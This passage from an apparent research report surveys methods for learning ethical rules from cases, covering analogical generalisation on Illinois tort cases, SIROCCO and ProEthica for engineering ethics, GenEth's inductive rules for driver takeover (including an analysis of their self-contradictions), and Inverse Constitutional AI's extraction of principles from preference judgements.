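In *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (2022), Blass and Forbus later gave SAGE 29 Illinois court cases in which someone had trespassed. The descriptions recorded what happened and who trespassed, but gave no justification for calling it trespass. In one, a motorcyclist rides into a bank's car park at night, hits a chain across the exit and dies. In another, a neighbour destroys a fence that stands partly on the plaintiff's land, and the plaintiff's father later dies. A useful comparison would pair the motorcyclist with the neighbour, because both trespassed. SME instead paired the motorcyclist with the landowner in the fence case, because both were plaintiffs who owned something, and it paired the two deaths.

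No threshold solved the problem. Even at the very low threshold of 0.1, only three of the 29 cases merged. At 0.01 SAGE formed generalisations, but they did not capture what makes something a trespass. Descriptions also leave out things that every reader knows. Blass (2018), in *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Jim throwing rocks at Bob and Jim throwing crumpled paper at Bob. The sentences are almost the same, but a reader has to know what a rock does to a person to see that the cases differ.

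Blass and Forbus's revised method counts two cases as alike if the verdict on one can be correctly predicted from the other. It hides the new case's conclusion, maps a stored case onto the new one, and checks whether the mapping would have predicted the hidden conclusion. If so, it merges the two cases, however low their similarity score.

In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), Blass and Forbus tested this on 100 Illinois cases of assault, battery and trespass. They formed generalisations with a cutoff of 0.6 and used them in three ways, including turning them into explicit if-then rules. The table shows how many first answers correctly identified who did what to whom.

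| How the program decided | All 100 cases | 71 with someone liable | 29 with nobody liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analogy to generalisations and single cases | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Analogy to generalisations of liable cases only | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| Rules made from those generalisations | 47 | 23 | 24 |

The score of 47 overstates how well the rules did, because they got credit for a case with nobody liable whenever none of them applied. A program with no rules would have scored 29. Where someone was liable, the rules were right in 23 cases, about a third. LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text that is small and old by present standards, also got 23 of those cases right in a multiple-choice version of the test.

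Plain analogy solved 17 cases at the first attempt, and 46 when the program could make up to six attempts and was told after each whether it was right. Repeated attempts of this kind would be no use in a real dispute, but the improvement suggests that a good precedent was often near the top of the list without being first. Single cases also mattered more than in the 2015 experiment. Of the 17 cases solved at the first attempt, 11 had a single unmerged case as their precedent. It seems unwise to discard cases that don't fit a cluster when cases vary as much as real lawsuits do.

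### Principles defined by their cases

The justifications missing from the Illinois data are easier to find in professional ethics, where boards publish their reasons. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has had a Board of Ethical Review since 1954, which has issued more than 650 opinions on how the society's code applies to particular circumstances. The code requires engineers to put public safety first, for example, but this rule alone doesn't settle what an engineer should do when a client asks her to keep quiet about a defect.

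McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define a principle like "public safety" *intensionally*, by stating conditions that let one deduce when it applies. But whenever experts cite a principle to explain a decision, they link it to particular facts, and together these links define the principle *extensionally*, by its instances. On this view, an engineer learns what "public safety" requires mainly by seeing when the board has invoked it.

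McLaren built a program called SIROCCO on this idea. It takes an engineering-ethics case written in a restricted formal language, retrieves stored cases that look relevant, and compares their structure with that of the new case. It returns the parts of the code and the past cases that are likely to bear on the problem, and leaves the verdict to the user. Suppose the board once cited the duty to the public when an engineer found cracks in a block of flats and the owner told her to say nothing. In a new case, an engineer finds a faulty valve in a chemical plant and her manager orders her to leave it out of her report. The two cases may share few words, but the relations in them are the same, and SIROCCO was built to find this sort of resemblance.

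McLaren tested whether the links between principles and facts made a difference by comparing SIROCCO with a version that did not use them. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant than either the reduced version or a program that searched the full text of the cases. McLaren and Ashley, in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, had already reported that methods using this kind of information predicted more accurately than rival methods without it. The reasons people give for a verdict thus seem to contain information about how cases are alike that is missing from the wording of the cases. Finding the relevant principles does not settle what to do when two of them conflict.

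The most similar case in a library may not be similar enough to help. *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows* (2001) concludes from experiments with SIROCCO that the program would sometimes do better to report that it has no useful precedent, and adds three rules for deciding when.

ProEthica, a recent system, does a similar job with a language model. Rauch (2025) presents it in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* as an aid to professionals rather than a replacement for their judgement. ProEthica breaks each of the engineering board's opinions into nine components, including roles, principles and actions, and compares them separately. A user can ask for cases with similar roles but different actions, for instance, and see why the system treats two cases as related. Rauch and Weber (2027) tested this kind of method on 119 cases in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval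 for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*. It recovered the precedents the board had cited at three to eight times the rate of random choice, and did better than comparing whole sections of text. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. If an opinion cited three of the other 118 cases, a random pick would be right about 2.5% of the time, and eight times that is about 20%.

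### Alike in what respect?

ProEthica's users have to choose the respects in which cases should be alike. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that everyone who talks about likeness has to make this choice. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them alike says very little unless we say which respect we mean. For example, a passenger at an airport may group luggage by owner, while the pilot may group it by weight.

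The promise table can illustrate the mathematical form of Goodman's point. Its four features give 16 combinations. If every possible class of combinations counts as a respect in which its members are alike, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such classes. Any two combinations belong together to exactly 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them, because each of the other 14 can be either in the class or out of it. By this count, taking a paid shift (0011) is as similar to rushing a neighbour to hospital (1001) as it is to staying away on a whim (0001). Some pairs can be more alike than others only if some classes count for more than others. In ethics, the classes that ought to count are those that bear on right and wrong, but we hoped to learn which those are by comparing cases, so the method looks circular.

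Some people who build case-based programs accept the premise. Rissland (2006) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1958 remark that each problem domain has "its own relevant kinds of similarity", and adds that similarity depends on what one wants it for. *Truth-Teller*, an early program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, also relies on this idea. *Reasoning with Reasons in Case-Based Comparisons* (1995), which describes the program, says that reasoners need abstract knowledge of reasons and principles to decide which similarities and differences matter.

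But we can learn much about relevance from verdicts without first having a theory. Case 0011 shares three digits with both 0001 and 1011 but shares a verdict only with 0001, which is a reason to give emergency more weight than gain. If we compare cases only by emergency and release, as the sparse rule does, all the cases that match have the same verdict. Someone who had never thought about why promises bind could work this out from the verdicts. Blass and Forbus's revised method also learns from verdicts when it merges only cases that predict each other's conclusions. COMETH, a more recent system, clusters cases by how people judged them.

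This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, because the people giving the verdicts need not have any view about which features matter. But we still need assumptions. We can only use verdicts to choose among features that somebody has recorded. Even with the right features, the eight verdicts in the promise table leave eight combinations without a verdict, so 2⁸ = 256 different rules fit the table perfectly. To prefer the sparse rule, we have to assume that "no emergency and no release" is a more natural way to group cases than an arbitrary list of combinations.

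The choice of cases also matters. SAGE's frequencies measure how common a fact is among the merged cases, and a common fact may be irrelevant. Blass and Forbus describe a program learning what dinner is from examples. If nearly all the dinners take place in the evening, "evening" stays in the generalisation, and the program may wrongly infer that a festive afternoon dinner takes place in the evening. Similarly, if every permissible act in the library has an adult agent, "the agent is an adult" will have a frequency of 1, and adding more permissible acts by adults will never remove that fact. To find out whether it matters, someone has to supply a case in which the agent is a child.

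## Extracting explicit rules by logical induction

SAGE merges permissible acts to extract the facts they share, but it cannot determine which of those facts matter. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, also uses the cases with the opposite verdict. An ILP program searches for conditions that hold in one group of cases and fail in the other, and writes them as logical rules that a person can read.

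*Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) lists three inputs for such a program. *Positive examples* belong to the category that the rule should pick out, and *negative examples* do not. *Background knowledge* is the set of facts and definitions that the program can use to build its rules. A rule *covers* an example if the example follows from the rule and the background knowledge together. As with GenEth's principles, the rule should be complete, covering every positive example, and consistent, covering no negative one.

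In the promise table, the category is "wrong", so the three wrong cases are the positive examples and the five permissible cases are the negative ones. A *top-down* search starts from the most general rule, that breaking a promise is always wrong. This rule is complete, but it also covers all the permissible cases. The program then looks for a condition that excludes permissible cases without excluding any wrong ones. "Anna gains by it" fails because it excludes the wrong case in which she stays away on a whim. Only "no emergency" and "no release" keep all three wrong cases, and "no emergency" excludes more of the permissible ones.

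| Rule so far | Wrong cases covered (of 3) | Permissible cases covered (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always wrong | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong if there is no emergency | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong if there is no emergency and no release | 3 | 0 |

A *bottom-up* search starts from a specific rule, such as "wrong if 0011", and drops conditions until the rule also covers the other wrong cases. In this example, it reaches the same sparse rule.

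The program does not have to examine all 256 rules that fit the promise table. Whoever sets it up limits the conditions it may use, and a top-down search can stop at the first rule that fits. The method therefore builds in the assumption that favours the sparse rule.

ILP can also learn rules about relations. Given facts about who died in each of the two bomb cases and what stopped the explosion, a program can express the rule that an act is wrong if it kills someone whose death is what saves the others. But somebody has to supply those facts, and Cropper and Dumančić report that critics often complain about how much ILP depends on hand-made background knowledge. With too little of it, the program may be unable to express a good rule, and irrelevant knowledge makes it learn worse.

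### A forerunner in medicine

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, used inductive logic programming (ILP) to fill a gap in the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that each binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. He relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a particular case. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and proposed to learn a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

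Their program, MedEthEx, deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The refusal may risk no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it may forgo no benefit, a small one or a large one. The patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

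Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. In one, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would probably save his life, and the doctor should accept his refusal. In another, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and the doctor should try again. From these and two similar cases, the program learned that the doctor should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal either risks some harm or forgoes a large benefit.

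Working through all 18 cases by hand shows that the learned rule gives exactly one answer in each. This is easier than it sounds, because the duties can conflict in only one way in this dilemma. Preventing harm and doing good never count in favour of accepting the refusal, while respect for autonomy always does.

### Learning when a car should take over

MedEthEx had its duties and scales from the start, whereas in GenEth, Anderson and Anderson let an ethicist add them while entering cases. Their worked example is a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving his lane or about to hit something. The decision involves five duties, always listed in this order: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing harm to people.

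GenEth represents an action as a list of five scores, positive where the action satisfies a duty and negative where it violates one. In Case 2, a driver keeps drifting in and out of his lane with nothing ahead of him. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving him alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so GenEth subtracts the second list from the first and stores the result, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), as a positive example. Reversing the subtraction gives a negative example, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0).

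| Case | What happens | Better action | Difference in scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave him alone | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver drifts in and out of his lane on a clear road | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave him alone | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, and a car close behind will hit him if he brakes suddenly | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
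| 5 | The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | The driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

A rule in GenEth consists of one or more clauses joined by "or", and each clause sets lower bounds on the differences between two actions' scores on each duty. Action a is preferable to action b if, for some clause j, Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i. Here Δdᵢ is a's score on duty i minus b's, and vᵢⱼ is the lower bound that clause j sets for that duty. A bound at the lowest possible value is always met, so it can be left out of the written clause.

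GenEth starts with every bound at its lowest, which means that the rule prefers every action to every other. It then raises the bounds until the rule covers no negative example. If this loses a positive example, it adds a new clause for that example. Cases 1, 2 and 4 show how the rule grows:

1. In Case 1 only autonomy differs, by 2 in the positive example and −2 in its mirror image. Raising one bound is enough, and the rule becomes "autonomy ≥ −1".
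2. Case 2 has an autonomy difference of −2, so this rule misses it and wrongly covers its mirror image. GenEth adds the condition "lane ≥ −1" to the clause, which excludes the mirror image, and writes a new clause, "lane ≥ 1", to cover Case 2.
3. Case 3 already fits. Case 4 does not, because its autonomy difference is −2 and its lane difference is 0, and again the rule covers the mirror image. GenEth adds "harm prevention ≥ −3" to the clause about autonomy, and a third clause, "collision ≥ 1", for Case 4.

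The clause learned for Case 4 is odd. Taking control is better by only 1 at preventing a collision but by 4 at preventing harm, so harm is surely the main reason to take over. The clause "harm prevention ≥ 1" would have fitted the first four cases just as well, so the verdicts made some clause necessary but did not determine which duty it should mention.

From all six cases, GenEth learned a rule with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it satisfies any of them.

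| Clause | Conditions on the differences | Training cases it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane | Lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Collision | Collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| Harm | Harm prevention ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Speed | Speed ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ −1 | 5 |
| Autonomy | Autonomy, lane, speed and harm prevention all ≥ −1 | 1 |

(The text of the paper links Case 1 to the speed clause and Case 5 to the autonomy clause, but the scores show that it should be the other way round.)

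In Anderson and Anderson's informal summary of the rule, staying in lane is important, and the car should avoid collisions and harm to people and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The exception for speeding comes from Case 3, in which the driver is on the way to hospital. Without the condition on harm, the speed clause would cover the mirror image of Case 3.

The rule could be sparser. The harm clause covers Case 4 too, so the rule would still fit all six cases without the collision clause. The two versions differ only on new cases, such as one in which the car is about to scrape a wall and nobody would get hurt.

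### The same scores and opposite verdicts

GenEth gets its features from a dialogue with an ethicist. In an earlier paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson describe a dialogue about a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. It should notify the overseer if the patient will come to harm, and GenEth gets a duty to minimise harm from this first case.

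The next patient refuses a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the system should not notify. She enters "benefit" as the relevant feature and notes that the better action lacks it. GenEth infers a duty to *minimise* benefit and prompts her to confirm it. She declines, so it infers a duty to maximise benefit instead. The better action then satisfies no duty more than the worse one does, which the program does not allow. It prompts her for another reason not to notify, and she adds respect for the patient's autonomy.

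Two later cases get the same scores as this one but the opposite verdict. The table gives the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

| What happens | Difference at first | Better action | What the ethicist changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient refuses a medicine with a small benefit | Benefit 2, autonomy −2 | Do not notify | Nothing |
| The patient refuses a medicine that would make debilitating symptoms vanish | Benefit 2, autonomy −2 | Notify | A finer scale: the difference in benefit becomes 4 |
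| The patient will not respond at all to a reminder about a medicine with a small benefit | Benefit 2, autonomy −2 | Notify | A new feature: interaction, with a difference of 2 |

No rule based only on the original scores can fit these verdicts, so GenEth flags each conflict for the ethicist to resolve. With the finer scale, the program can learn the clause "benefit ≥ 3", which covers the medicine for debilitating symptoms and excludes the one for minor discomfort. The case of the silent patient leads to the clause "interaction ≥ 1".

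Catching such conflicts is an advantage over ordinary casuistry, in which someone can judge two similar cases differently for years without noticing. However, GenEth cannot distinguish a good distinction from an excuse. An ethicist from the town that tolerates broken promises to foreigners could resolve every conflict by making "foreigner" a feature.

### When the rule prefers both actions

The driving rule fits all six of its cases but contradicts itself on others. Anderson and Anderson do not discuss these contradictions. The calculations below are this report's own, and anyone can repeat them from the published clauses.

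Suppose one action keeps the car in its lane and hits a man, while another takes it partly over the line and misses him. The first action scores 1 higher on staying in lane and 4 lower on preventing harm, so the difference is (0, 1, 0, 0, −4). This satisfies the lane clause, so the rule ranks hitting the man above missing him. Reversing the subtraction gives (0, −1, 0, 0, 4), which satisfies the harm clause, so the rule also ranks missing him above hitting him.

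The same thing can happen when the car decides whether to take over. A driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automatic control would steer him back. If we score leaving the lane as in Case 2 and the danger to the pedestrian as in Case 6, taking control differs from leaving the driver alone by (0, 2, −2, 0, −2). The lane clause favours taking control and the harm clause favours leaving him alone.

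Completeness and consistency do not exclude this, because they concern only the training examples. GenEth checks that the rule covers the six positive examples and none of their six mirror images. For other pairs of actions, it does not check that the rule's answer changes when the actions are swapped. The lane clause has no condition on harm because Case 2 is the only training case in which the actions differ on staying in lane, and nobody is in danger in that case. The speed clause has such a condition because of the trip to hospital.

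Anderson and colleagues had already distinguished two ways in which a clause goes beyond its training case. If a new action, relative to its alternative, does at least as well on every duty as the better action did in the training case, it is common sense to prefer it too. A clause may also cover cases that score lower than the training case on some duties. They call this extension somewhat speculative, but think it safe to assume the rule is right in such cases until someone produces evidence against it. The case of the man in the road falls in the speculative part in both directions.

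Such contradictions are common among the possible combinations of differences. On the scales that the six cases establish, differences in collision, speed and harm prevention range from −4 to 4, and differences in lane and autonomy from −2 to 2, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225 combinations. In 12,995 of them, or 71%, the rule makes each action preferable to the other. In the remaining 5,230, it makes exactly one preferable. Real driving would not produce all combinations equally often, so the 71% does not estimate how often a car would face a contradiction.

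If a preference in both directions counts as a tie, the driving rule treats hitting the man and crossing the line as equally good. GenEth's starting rule relies on this reading, since it prefers every action to every other and is meant to express that all actions are equally good. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, propose that a machine sort its possible actions by such a rule and choose any that tie for first place.

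Sorting also requires the preference to be *transitive*: if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. Anderson and Anderson hold that a principle of this kind can define a transitive relation, but the driving rule does not. A third action, braking in time without leaving the lane, shows why. Under the rule, hitting the man is preferable to crossing the line because of the lane clause, and crossing the line is preferable to braking because the autonomy clause allows a loss of 1 on staying in lane. But hitting the man is not preferable to braking, since the difference is (0, 0, 0, 0, −4) and no clause allows that. A program that sorts these actions could therefore get different results depending on which pairs it compares first.

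Anderson and Anderson recognise a milder form of the problem. In an example with one duty, the rule "difference ≥ −1" fits a positive example of 2 and a negative one of −2, but it also covers a difference of 0, where neither action is better. They give this as a reason for treating verdicts on new cases as provisional, and correct the rule to "difference ≥ 1". More cases would also improve the driving rule. If an ethicist entered the case of the swerving driver and judged that the car should leave him alone, GenEth could exclude the mirror image by adding "harm prevention ≥ −1" to the lane clause. The collision clause would still have no condition on harm, and correcting that would require another case. GenEth can prompt the ethicist for cases with combinations of duties that the rule does not yet include, so a longer dialogue might well have produced some of these cases.

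A simpler precaution is to apply the rule in both directions and refer the decision to a person whenever it ranks each action above the other. By the count above, the rule would then settle 29% of the combinations. A car about to hit someone has no time to consult a person, so its designers would have to find the conflicts beforehand.

### What five ethicists thought

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. They gave each of five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the program's.

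About 60% of the questions were training cases. The rules were constructed to return the ethicist's verdict on those cases, so agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the verdict but not that the rules generalise. The test included all six driving cases and only two new driving questions. One was about a driver who slightly exceeds the speed limit, and the other was about a driver who starts to brake for a bale of hay, with no mention of a car behind him.

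One of the five ethicists also worked on the project, and agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so their answers matched the program's in 95 out of 112 cases, or 85%. That is far above the 50% expected from guessing between two actions. There was no question on which most of the ethicists disagreed with the program. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma for which MedEthEx was built.

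Anderson and Anderson call the result promising and expect to improve it by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more pointedly. This would probably raise the score, but it would also make the test easier to pass for the wrong reason, because a question that steers an ethicist towards the program's features makes her less likely to notice something in the full description that the feature scores leave out. The test supports the claim that the verdicts in the case base are not peculiar to one ethicist, but it gives much less support to the rules on new cases. It could reveal that a rule prefers each of two actions to the other only if somebody asked about such a case and compared the rule's two answers.

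### Logic or statistics

One of Anderson and Anderson's reasons for using ILP instead of better-known methods is that cases on which ethicists agree are scarce. Cropper and Dumančić also consider ILP's ability to learn from few examples a strength. ILP programs can often learn from a handful, and sometimes from one, while many statistical methods need far more. But a program that learns from six cases has to rely on assumptions for situations those cases don't cover. The driving cases contain no conflict between staying in lane and saving a life, so no learning method could have determined from them which matters more.

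A *support vector machine* is a statistical method that represents cases as points in a space and looks for the boundary that best separates the two verdicts. Anderson and Anderson accept that it can handle complicated relations between duties, but object that its results explain almost nothing. They also object that, although researchers can extract rules from it afterwards, these may conflict with one another or leave some cases undecided. The objection about explanation is a good one, but the one about conflicting rules also applies to GenEth, at least in the driving example.

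*Decision trees* are a closer alternative, and people can usually read them. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the difference in speed is at least 1, until it reaches a verdict. According to Anderson and Anderson, a rule taken from a tree trained on the driving cases is harder to understand than GenEth's and covers fewer new cases. But covering more new cases is an advantage only if the verdicts are right, and GenEth's driving rule covers so many partly because it accepts both answers. A tree could have the same problem, since it could also be used to judge the two directions separately.

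It is also doubtful that GenEth needs logic programming. Cropper and Dumančić say ILP differs from other machine learning mainly in using logical relations where most methods use tables. GenEth's cases are rows of numbers that would fit in a table, and Anderson and Anderson say the domain does not seem to require predicate logic, the kind that can express relations. They also argue that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. This is true of MedEthEx's training cases if no duty may have a negative weight, but it is not true of the six driving cases.

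The best argument for explicit rules is that people can trace a decision back to its source. If the car takes over from a speeding driver, an engineer can point to the speed clause and to Case 5. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes this kind of explanation as a system's ability to state the causes of its output in terms an average user understands. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) adds formal argumentation to an agent that chooses its actions by a principle learned through ILP.

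A traceable reason can still be a bad one. If the car steers a swerving driver back towards a pedestrian, the engineer can trace the decision to the lane clause, and the clause to a case of a man drifting about on an empty road, which does not justify the decision. But she can see at once that the reason is bad and which condition is missing. With a support vector machine, she might have to test thousands of situations to find the same fault, and she still would not know which training case had caused it.

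## Extracting rules in ordinary language with language models

GenEth can build rules only from duties that an ethicist has entered. A language model can take the cases as written stories and generate rules in ordinary words, without a fixed list of features.

Suppose a language model reads the eight stories in the promise table, without their four-digit codes, and proposes three rules. On a natural reading, they would give these results:

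| Proposed rule | Cases it condemns | Correct | Mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is wrong to break a promise for money | 0011, 0010, 0110, 1011 | 2 | 2 |
| It is wrong to let down someone who is counting on you | 0011, 0001, 1001, 0101, 1011 | 2 | 3 |
| It is wrong to break a promise without a good excuse | 0011, 0010, 0001 | 3 | 0 |

The third rule fits every verdict, but only because its reader already knows that an emergency is a good excuse and a paid shift is not. The other rules also depend on how the reader interprets them. In case 1011, for example, Anna is paid for rushing her neighbour to hospital, and a reader who takes "for money" to describe her motive would not condemn her.

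Verbal rules also have an advantage here, because the third rule, unlike the sparse rule, at least lets someone ask whether the changed circumstances of Sidgwick's promiser are a good excuse.

### From choices to a list of principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to give feedback for training a model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this. It starts with people's judgements, each a choice between two chatbot answers, and looks for a list of principles that reproduces them. Most of these choices have little to do with right and wrong, but the method could be used on pairs of acts like GenEth's.

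The task is to find a list c of at most n principles that maximises the agreement between p_o and p_M(c). Here p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of answers and the choice someone made between them. It proposes several rules that might explain the choice, each in ten words or fewer and beginning "Select the response that". It does this under two sets of instructions, one of which asks for bad qualities, because a single set produced too little variety.
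2. A second model converts each rule into numbers that represent its meaning, and a clustering program groups rules whose numbers are similar.
3. The program keeps one rule from each cluster at random. A later refinement, *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), keeps the rule nearest the cluster's centre.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair. The rule can favour either answer or be irrelevant.
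5. The program discards rules that do not help and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

To check the list, a language model receives only the principles and a pair of answers, and has to choose.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on three artificial sets of 30 pairs, each set built from three known principles. One set contained arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. Another favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those choices. They then used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They produced each list of five principles from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. The table gives average agreement over six runs.

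| Choices to reproduce | Model that made the choices | Agreement without a list | Agreement with a list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

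Only the AlpacaEval rows test the lists on new pairs. On the original AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o did slightly better without a list, because it already shared most of the annotators' preferences. The 68% is therefore weak evidence about the list. The reversed choices are a better test, since GPT-4o usually gets them wrong unless the list changes its choices.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most. Replacing them with a random selection of principles reduced agreement from 87% to 52% on the arbitrary tastes and from 66% to 41% on the reversed AlpacaEval choices. A language model's first explanation of a choice is evidently not much better than a guess until someone compares it with other choices.

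On the arbitrary tastes, agreement also rose with the length of the list, from 52% with one principle to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles would have been enough if the method had recovered exactly the three behind the data.

The data closest to moral judgements in these experiments came from people picking the less harmful of two answers, often to requests designed to provoke a harmful one. The method used 100 of these choices to produce lists of principles that helped GPT-4o-mini reproduce 1,000 others. Every list included a principle against promoting illegal actions. Lists made from choices of the more *helpful* answer did not work well on this collection, presumably because the safest reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), which presents COMETH, does use moral judgements and has a language model write features,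 such as the victim's consent, to describe each cluster.

### How much the reader supplies

A rule stated in ordinary language is more complex than its word count suggests. To follow "Avoid needless harm," a reader has to know that a dentist's drill hurts but is usually needed, that a practical joke may hurt and is not needed, and perhaps whether embarrassment counts as harm. Writing the rule for a program that knew none of this would take many pages. The phrase "just title" similarly made Noonan's definition of usury look simpler than it was.

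The formula for the task includes M, the model that follows the list. GPT-4o wrote the lists for the reversed AlpacaEval choices. When following these lists, it reached 66% agreement with the choices, while GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39%. Findeis and colleagues also gave the best of the lists to two Claude 3 models, which reached 59% and 60% agreement, compared with 70% for GPT-4o.

Even GPT-4o's success may be due less to the five principles than it seems. One of the lists included "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". A capable model might respond by picking the worse answer every time, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such principles can have that effect even on pairs the principles don't cover. Reversing each choice GPT-4o made without a list gave 72% agreement, more than the lists achieved on average.

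A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they disagree. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list is therefore "not yet an executable decision rule". They used six language models to produce lists of 30 principles from three collections of choices. They then applied each list in several ways, including having a model read the whole list and choose, and counting how many principles favoured each answer. They also tried a revised method that discards weak principles early and has a model rewrite mediocre ones based on where they succeeded and failed.

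| Measured on new pairs | Original method | Revised method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with people when a model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Agreement with people by majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| How often the two procedures choose the same answer | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Many of the original principles were either so narrow that they hardly ever applied or so vague that they left the decision to the reader. The revised ones tend to be longer and to include exceptions. One, for example, is a preference for concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". With more detail written down, a simple count did almost as well as a language model.

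But the revision did little to make models interpret each principle the same way. When two models both judged one of the original principles relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, and the revision raised this only to 73.0%. Chance agreement would be 50%, and a single model gave the same verdict on 80.5% of repeated readings. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore noise, but some comes from different interpretations of the same words.

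Even "do what most of these principles recommend" is simple for a reader who can count, but takes a large decision tree to write out. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves, or end points, to compute the majority of d yes/no votes when d is odd. With 29 principles, half of the 2²⁹ possible combinations of votes, or 2²⁸, have a "yes" majority. A branch can end in "yes" only after 15 "yes" votes, because otherwise the remaining votes could overturn the result. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so each "yes" leaf covers at most 2¹⁴ combinations, and the tree needs at least 2²⁸ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 16,384 "yes" leaves. A tree that follows the first relevant principle in a fixed order needs only 59 leaves. Whether a rule counts as sparse therefore depends partly on the form it is written in.

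### The same choices, different reasons

Two very different lists of principles can reproduce people's choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues compared two lists that different models had extracted from PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, many of them about values and controversial subjects. On new pairs of answers, agreement with people's choices was 65.7% for the first list and 66.0% for the second. The first includes principles about understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships. The second favours answers that invite further discussion, give practical advice about cash flow and avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures". The comparison shows that a good score cannot establish which list gives people's reasons. It doesn't show how often such different lists score alike, because the researchers picked these two for their close scores.

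Findeis and colleagues do not claim that their principles caused the original choices. Their most accurate list for the ordinary AlpacaEval choices begins "Select the response that includes redundant information". Hardly anyone wants redundancy, but people may have preferred longer answers for their other content. A list extracted from moral verdicts would have the same limitation, since judges can agree on a verdict for different reasons.

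One remedy is to collect reasons along with the choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot says it does not speak that language and asks for English. In the other, which is much longer, it names the two words it cannot understand and offers to help once the user explains them. An annotator preferred the longer answer and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Anyone who saw only the choice might instead infer a rule in favour of detail.

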